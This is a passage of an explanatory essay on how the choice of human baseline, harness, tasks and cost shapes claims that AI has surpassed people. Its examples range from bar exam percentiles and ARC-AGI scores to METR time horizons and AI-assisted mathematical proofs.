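GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last drop, from the 62nd percentile to the 48th, comes mostly from leaving out first-time test-takers who failed. First-timers average 287.6 points, and most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. If scores follow a bell curve on which 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298, about 30% of them fail. Out of every 100 first-timers, GPT-4 would then beat 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%. Martínez gives 48% in his summary and 45% in his detailed results.

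He told the New York State Bar Association that first-time test-takers were the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile was supposed to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, in which case he would use the people who passed (NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). The researchers who had originally given GPT-4 the exam rejected his lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

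Martínez seems to be right that the February group is a poor comparison for aspiring lawyers, since most of its members had just failed the exam. The choice between the other groups depends on the question. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 did well enough for a licence doesn't need a percentile, because its 298 is above the passing score of 270 whoever else took the exam. Burden recommends fixed standards of this kind for AI, partly because a rank depends as much on the other candidates as on the one being ranked.

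The people sitting the exam also had no books, whereas Martínez argues that GPT-4 was in effect taking an open-book exam, since it had absorbed so much text in training. The exam is useful for people because those who pass usually have other abilities that lawyers need. Burden doubts that it is equally informative about a machine. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so none of these percentiles applies to current models.

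### One annotator, and two testers out of nine

In the ImageNet competition, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. For years, researchers quoted a human error rate of 5.1%. That figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, who practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12% of 258 images wrong.

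In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% and described this as surpassing human-level performance. The human benchmark was one careful graduate student, Karpathy. The program that won the 2013 competition, with an error rate of 11.7%, was already about as accurate as the second annotator, who had practised less. If the second annotator had been the benchmark, machines would have reached human level more than a year earlier. Many of the categories were dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart without practice.

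The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC Prize puzzles, describes a group rather than any one person. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept those that at least two people had solved. On average, about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to score AI models, so the average tester scored roughly 53% or less. A model that scores 70% is therefore 30 points below the published human score but at least 17 points above the average tester.

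OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about the same as the average tester, but the leaderboard made it look barely half as good as a human. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. The leaderboard for the first version of the puzzles was easier to interpret, because its human score of 98% came from one person who had attempted all 100 private puzzles.

The 100% is still useful because it shows that each puzzle can be solved by some people, which the organisers needed to know when they chose the puzzles. As a standard for machines, though, it is like the score of a group that gets credit for a puzzle if any member solves it. The average might also understate the testers' ability. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so anyone who wanted to earn more had a good reason to skip the hard ones.

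### Pay, votes and a glimpse of a picture

Around 2020, language models overtook the human scores on several popular tests of reading and reasoning, and some researchers began to call the models' abilities superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. The best systems beat people on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE.

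On almost every task, the people and the machines answered different sets of questions. The machines took the whole test, while the people often answered a random sample of 100 questions, which in one task was 3% of the total. The people's pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and machines led on a task that paid $3.60. Some of the official answers were also wrong or doubtful. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true". A person who reads the passage carefully loses a point, while a machine can gain one by learning quirks in its training data.

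For most of the tasks, the human score was the majority vote of several people. Voting can make a large difference. Suppose that five people each answer 80% of questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

A machine that gets 90% right would beat each of the five people but lose to their vote. Real people tend to find the same questions difficult, so voting helps less than in this example, but it still replaces an individual standard with a team standard, while the label on the chart stays the same. For six of the tasks, the organisers also admitted only workers who had scored at least the median during training, so the voters weren't a typical sample of the people who signed up.

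Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but also that nobody had shown people to be better. Low pay makes the human score too low, while a majority vote raises it, so the errors don't all favour the machines. Today's models are far stronger than the ones Declerck and colleagues discussed, and a large enough lead would remain after most of these corrections.

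Documentation of human scores hasn't improved much since then. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests in which a person or a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

They then measured how much such details matter. In the main experiment, people answered 960 questions about pictures, each question reduced to two possible answers. Sometimes they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, and sometimes for as long as they liked. They saw the question either before the picture or only afterwards.

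| How people saw the picture | Question shown only afterwards | Question shown beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| For 80 milliseconds | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
| For as long as they liked | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who had a glimpse and weren't told the question in advance, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time. Whether the other seven of those 13 surpassed humans depends on which of these conditions people were tested under, and hardly any of the 101 reports mention this.

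Human scores also depend on the tools people have. On one test that requires finding small objects in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the published one covers more questions with more possible answers. Much of the difference is probably because the participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the objects may have been too small to see on their screens.

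These problems are easy to fix. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, AI developers should state how many people took a test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently.

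### Measuring machines in human hours

METR measures how hard a task is by how long skilled people take to do it, rather than comparing a model's score with a person's. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

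To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the horizon, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A 50% success rate is not much use to an employer who needs reliable work, and the horizon shrinks considerably as the required rate rises. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Putting both numbers into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.8, which implies a horizon of half a minute at 99%. The curve may not hold that far out, but the calculation shows why a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% couldn't simply take over two-hour jobs.

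The horizon has grown very quickly.

| Model | Period | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original paper.

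The skilled people whose times set this standard were mostly outsiders to the work. When METR compared contractors with the maintainers who look after the same code every day, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers'. At the current doubling time, models would reach any given horizon 8 to 15 months later if measured against maintainers instead of contractors. Contractors are a reasonable standard for a company that would otherwise hire someone new, and maintainers for one thinking of replacing its own staff.

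METR also counts only the times of people who finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons would change more, by a factor of 2.3, if METR's testers had all been faster or slower than typical by about as much as individuals differ. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is much better established than the horizons themselves. The doubling time might change more if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

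Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the 26 AI systems it examined. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

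For the longest tasks, there may be no human measurement. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were at least eight hours long. METR had timed people on only five of those, and its staff estimated the rest. Timing people is expensive, because having two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. The uncertainty is correspondingly large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks.

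METR extended the tasks again in November and added some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design a test that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

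Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, and the METR-based horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark. The choice of human could explain part of it, if the companies timed tasks by how long they took employees who already knew the code. But METR's largest figure for that effect is a factor of 18, which would still leave real work looking considerably harder than METR's tasks.

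### Colleagues, teams and organisations

An employer usually compares a new worker with the people who already do the job. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did the same with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A firm that would otherwise hire an inexperienced contractor might set a lower standard and accept the same work.

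A team is harder to replace than any one of its members because they can specialise and catch one another's mistakes. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" that Lifland and colleagues forecast has to be preferable to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI, which most of them now use every day. This comparison is sensible if the question is what AI can do without people, but a company deciding whether to dismiss its researchers would want to know what they could do with AI.

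Nobody has tested a machine against a whole organisation in a controlled way, and doing so would be difficult. No individual could design and build an airliner, but companies do it over many years, with thousands of specialists, suppliers and test flights. Most AI tests last hours or days. METR's horizon can't simply be extrapolated to such projects. Ten people working for a year put in about 20,000 hours, or 500 working weeks, and at the current pace the horizon would grow 500-fold in under three years. But a year's work for ten people is different from ten years' work for one. Team members spend some of their time dividing up the work and explaining it to one another, which a machine might not need to do, and some of them know things that no single expert would learn in ten years.

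Organisations can also make worse decisions than their best members. A committee may reject a good idea that one of its members would have accepted, much as the World Team's vote could overrule its best player. A machine that makes better decisions than a particular company may therefore not make better decisions than the company's best employee.

### All of humanity

A tester can't recruit the whole human race, but can compare a machine with it by using a mathematical problem that has been famous for decades, because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The best-known result of those weeks was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, in which a machine did what no person or group of people had managed. Mathematicians had worked on the question since the 1930s, and there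 had been a $1 million prize for an answer since 2000.

When a machine solves an open problem, how much that reveals about human ability depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. Some open problems have occupied only a few specialists for a few months, so a machine that solves one may have had little competition. This is less likely for older and better-known problems. Even then, people might have solved the problem ten years later, so solving it first is a matter of speed as well as ability.

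Choosing the problems after the results are known would also be misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, and in one year machines solve 50 of them while mathematicians working without machines solve 30 others. Each side has solved problems the other couldn't solve that year, but a list of only the machines' successes wouldn't show this. It would be better to publish the list of problems in advance and count how many each side solves over the same period. So many mathematicians now use machines that it would be hard to keep the human side free of them, so the number of problems people solved each year before 2025 may be the best substitute. Mathematicians could also reasonably ask how much of the machines' success was due to the people who chose the problems and guided the work.

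Machines learned their mathematics from people, but that doesn't mean humanity deserves the credit for their proofs. Mathematicians learn from earlier mathematicians too, and nobody credits their teachers with a new theorem. People can also learn from a proof once a machine publishes it. A comparison with humanity therefore needs a date, because what humanity knows includes what people have already learned from machines.

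Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, even one that no person could have found. Burden points out that a game like Go has clear rules for deciding who has won, but that testing a system that looks for breast cancer in X-rays requires experts to prepare the data. If the machine disagrees with all the experts, their labels can't show that it is right. Doctors can sometimes settle the matter by waiting to see which patients develop cancer. People can check forecasts and engineering designs in a similar way, by seeing whether the predicted event happens or the bridge stands.

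Nothing comparable exists for much work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a direction for research or assessing a philosophical argument. If people mark the answers, a machine with better judgement than the markers could lose points for disagreeing with them. Researchers can instead look for contradictions among a machine's answers, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. But Burden notes that this method fails when a machine's false beliefs are consistent with one another.

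## What counts as the machine

For more than three centuries, the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations by hand. Observatories, almanac offices and armies hired computers, and during the Second World War the US Army employed a large group of them, mostly women, to work out the paths of artillery shells. A computer in those years usually had a desk calculator, a procedure written by someone else, and colleagues who checked the results. Anyone measuring how fast a computer could work had to decide which of these to include.

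People who compare humans with today's computers also have to decide what they mean by "computer", because the word can refer to at least six things. Several of them involve agents, AI models that pursue a goal through many steps.

| Machine | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A trained model that receives a question and produces an answer | A model solving one of ARC Prize's earlier puzzles |
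| Model with a harness and tools | The model plus software that stores its notes or runs its code | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features |
| Many copies | Thousands of agents that share their findings | OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Best of all existing systems | Whichever machine does best on each task | The top score on a leaderboard |
| System guided by people | Machines plus the people who steer them | Google DeepMind's agents and the mathematician Carlo Pagano |
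| System with unlimited computing money | Anything that could run today if nobody minded the bill | A laboratory's most expensive experiments |

The categories overlap. For example, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used many copies of a model, had people guiding it and cost millions of dollars. Even a trained model by itself is partly an abstraction, because it is a long list of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it.

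Running many copies helps most when a right answer is easy to recognise. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem and 10,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and a proof checker can pick out the successful one. If the task is to choose a business strategy, the copies may produce 10,000 different strategies, and someone still has to choose among them. In practice, the gain is also smaller than this calculation suggests, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places.

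### The team behind Deep Blue

Deep Blue, which won the 1997 chess match, was an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. It also had a team of engineers and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, who played practice games against it and helped prepare its openings, though people usually remember the match as one machine beating one man. The rules let the team change the program between games, and the team did, so the machine that won the last game was slightly different from the one that lost the first.

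Kasparov also had helpers and could prepare between games. But nobody was allowed to choose Deep Blue's moves during a game. After the second game, Kasparov suspected that somebody had, which IBM denied. His complaint relied on a distinction most people would accept, that help before a game goes into making the player, while help during the game adds another player.

That distinction works well for chess because a game has a clear beginning and end. The games in ARC-AGI-3 do too, but GPT-6 Astra's score on them varied by 37 points depending on what ARC Prize counted as the machine.

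### The games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which ARC Prize has published 25. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowing a language or culture wouldn't help.

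ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played at a testing centre in San Francisco to provide the human baseline. (The paper counts 486 people, who tried 414 candidate games.) Each person had a 90-minute session and one attempt at each game. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had finished it, so the human score of 100% again describes a group. On the 25 public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

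The score depends on how many actions a machine needs to finish each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule as

level score = (baseline actions / machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A machine that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. If the baseline were 8, it would score (8/20)² = 16%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. A machine that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all the games.

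Only actions that change the game count toward the score. A machine can reason between moves for any length of time without losing points, whereas the testers had to stop each game after 30 minutes. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, not how much thinking.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. In April ARC Prize changed it to the median player on each level, because a lucky early choice could save many moves in some games and the organisers didn't want one unusually efficient run to set the standard. They also raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, so a player could make up for one poor level. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together would raise scores by about half a percentage point.

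That estimate dates from when every leading model scored below 1%, and the effect could be much larger for a machine close to human level. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 10, a machine that took 10 would have scored 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

The baseline leaves out unsuccessful players, so for the last level of the game that only two of 14 people finished, it comes from the slower of those two. The forum user momom2 calls the claim that humans score 100% and machines less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose a measure that would produce the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published the rule and the human data, and a baseline needs someone who finished. But the label "human, 100%" does leave out the people who got stuck. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our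 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward between moves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the conversation gets too long, summarises the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

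ARC Prize reported results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. These are three of them.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its score at the highest setting with the standard harness. Memory evidently mattered much more than extra reasoning. The headline scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, are each the best of six runs. Picking the best run makes little difference with the adapter, where the worst run scored 96.7%, but scores with the standard harness went as low as 17.5%.

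Astra also used the adapter when it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. It took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, so it would probably have beaten the old second-best baseline on many levels too.

The choice of harness also distorted comparisons between models. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high as Sol's score.

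Whether Astra surpassed humans on this test depends on which humans it is compared with, as well as on the harness. With the standard harness, it fell well short of the median finisher, but it beat that baseline with the adapter. Astra seems to be ahead of the average tester, who scored 48%, with either harness. This comparison is rough because the 48% is for the public games. ARC Prize described those as easier than the private ones in its April paper, but as harder in its later testing policy.

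Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. So the choice of harness changes even which company has the best machine.

### What a game costs

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 at OpenAI's retail prices, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 a session, and they tried about nine games each, which comes to $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per attempt.

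However, Astra finished nearly everything it tried, while people finished 42% of the public games. If people finish the same share of the private games, each finished game costs $12.78 / 0.42 plus a $5 bonus, or about $35, and Astra costs about ten times as much. Either ratio exceeds the limit of five times the cost of human labour in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. If the price of the same performance fell by a factor of four each year, Astra's successors would meet that limit in six to 15 months.

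ARC Prize suggests that the energy a brain uses is a closer comparison than the tester's pay, since most of the fee is for their time and willingness to turn up. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra cost about half a million times as much.

But this figure compares a retail price with an electricity bill, and OpenAI's prices also have to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit. Even if electricity made up only 1% of the price, and OpenAI paid the same rate for it, Astra would have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain. Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than people do, but uses far more energy. An employer would still compare Astra's price with wages, because hiring a person costs more than the energy their brain uses.

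Astra's cheapest published run cost $17,332, although ARC Prize's testing policy limits a single run to $10,000. Spending more didn't reliably improve the score. With the standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791, while its run with maximum reasoning cost $26,098 and scored much higher.

### Which harness is fair

OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness predates Astra. When Sol did badly in July, Bigio and Sanders looked at its games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as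 much text. OpenAI trains its models with these features and includes them in its products. Bigio and Sanders therefore argue that a test without them doesn't measure the system people use.

ARC Prize replies that a common interface is the only way to compare models from different companies, and that a future AGI should manage with a minimal one. It was also worried about harnesses that contain other people's solutions. Its April paper describes a harness that a team at Duke University designed with a few public games in mind. On one game it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A high score with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

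ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness at all. It now publishes both kinds of result, with labels. According to Noqta, Chollet would allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users" but not harnesses that someone has made specially for the benchmark. (An API is the channel through which other companies' software uses a model.)

OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and someone who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably have played badly too. The adapter gives the model something every human player had, and it contains no hints about the games. The standard harness is more useful for ranking different companies' models, because a score with an adapter depends partly on how good the company's memory software is.

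Other harnesses contain a method for playing. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. The model was the same, but people had chosen the method it used.

Schema's results also show how the best of several attempts can stand in for a single machine's result. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again, either with a different model or with the same one reasoning for longer, and kept the higher score. If two systems each solve 80% of games and their failures are independent, 96% of games will be solved by at least one of them. But this gain depends on knowing which attempt was better. Zeng and colleagues used the benchmark's own score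 to decide, while the human testers had one attempt and no such help.

Models may soon make this boundary hard to draw. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize warned that these results reflect the model and its tools together, since its human testers had not even had a scratch pad. But a tool that a machine makes for itself during a test seems to be part of what the machine can do, just as making a rough sketch is part of what an engineer can do.

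### Who found the Navier–Stokes proof

A finished proof shows little of how many systems and people worked on it, so it can make a machine's achievement look simpler than it was. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to AI, the line below it to mathematicians at OpenAI, and the first sentence to 10,000 agents "under their direction".

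OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found that, according to the equations engineers use to describe fluids, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 1 September, researchers who had heard rumours that someone had solved two famous problems set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to find a counterexample.

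The researchers also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

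Crediting the proof to the unreleased model behind these agents is more accurate than crediting it to Astra, but it is still slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI was training that model at the time and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Astra showed that it can turn a difficult argument into one that a computer accepts. Few mathematicians have that skill, but it is different from the skill of finding the argument.

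The proof is also weak evidence about what one copy of the model could do. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would take 41 years to match that, and it would have to keep track of its ideas throughout. Perhaps most of the text was wasted and a single copy could have succeeded with much less, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether that is true.

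The effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent more than the value of the prize, which it says it does not intend to claim. The proof should count as a success if the question is what machines can do at any price, but it is much weaker evidence of what a mathematics department could afford.

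Under Kasparov's distinction, the researchers were part of the system that found the proof, because they made decisions while the agents were working. The decisions OpenAI describes resemble those of a research director who chooses the problems, moves staff between them and tells one group what another has found. None of these decisions was a step in the mathematics, and mathematicians don't usually credit a theorem to the director, but the machines did not find the proof alone.

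### Carlo Pagano and the class groups

Google DeepMind's result of 2 December had just one outside guide. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with an object called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average.

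Cohen and Lenstra predicted that, for any odd prime *p*, the class groups of number systems that include the square root of a negative number contain on average exactly two elements that give the identity element when *p* copies are combined. This count always includes the identity itself. Davenport and Heilbronn had already proved the prediction for *p* = 3 in 1971. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), nobody proved it for the next prime, 5, until the DeepMind system did.

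Cogentic coordinates several agents that run on an internal version of Gemini 4. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind credits Cogentic with the initial discovery and the later advances, under Pagano's guidance. Pagano, who works at DeepMind and Concordia University, also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. 凤凰网 describes him as the only human collaborator and says Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean.

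"Under the guidance of" could mean that Pagano picked the problem and read the drafts, which would leave nearly all of the discovery to the machines, or that he told the agents which approach would work, which would make it a joint discovery. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Luong and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Pagano co-wrote, proposes grading results by how autonomously the AI worked. Readers would learn much more from such a grade than from a list of authors.

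A week earlier, Google had published six other papers by Cogentic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt to those papers. So Cogentic can do original mathematics without a guide, though this doesn't show that it could have proved the Cohen–Lenstra case without one. Running the same agents on the same problem without Pagano would be a fair test if they couldn't read the published proof. Neither result shows what Gemini 4 can do on its own, because Cogentic's way of dividing up the work may matter as much as the model.

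### What the machines learned from people

Even an agent that works without a guide has had a lot of human help. Language models learn from books, websites and computer code that people wrote. Companies also pay people to write good answers and rank the models' attempts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. One could argue from this that a model's ability is stored human ability.

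The history of Go is a good reason to doubt this. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it practised against itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The human games had been a convenient starting point, but they neither explained nor limited how well a machine could play. However, people invented Go and wrote the learning program.

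No one has trained a language model without human writing, so we can't run the same comparison for mathematics. But nobody had written down a proof for the 5-torsion case (the prediction for *p* = 5), so Cogentic can't have copied that proof. Its training on human writing doesn't matter when we ask whether people could have done this without machines, but it matters much more when we ask who deserves the money or the honour.

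Human work undermines a comparison when it contains the answers. ARC Prize's earlier puzzles use a particular number for each colour, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right numbers in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A good score on those puzzles might then come partly from practice on very similar ones, which the human testers had not had. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

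The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case because it followed years of human work on a similar approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been studying how an outside force could make the equations break down. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their idea with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In August, the two used language models to help prove that the equations for fluids without viscosity can break down. OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, and its agents might have found the earlier papers in a stored copy of the internet that they could read. If the agents used those papers, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve the same credit they would get from any mathematician who built on their work.

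Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof was unpublished when OpenAI's agents were working. They had used Codex in their research, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him saying that he got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether it happened.

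OpenAI points out that the two groups solved different versions of the problem without viscosity, and that their proofs differ significantly. That is good evidence against copying, though a model could learn a useful technique from a draft without reproducing its theorem. If that happened, the machine had help on this problem from two people whom nobody would list as part of the system. Outsiders can't check, because only OpenAI knows what went into the model.

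## Whether there is one moment of crossing, and what that means for a singularity

The choice of human, machine, tasks and price can move the date when machines surpass people by decades. The choice would hardly matter if machines went from worse than almost everyone to better than everyone in a few months, because every definition would then give nearly the same date. Several of the best-known writers on machine intelligence have expected roughly this kind of jump. Others think the question is badly posed, because abilities don't lie on a single scale.

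### Why machines might pass people quickly

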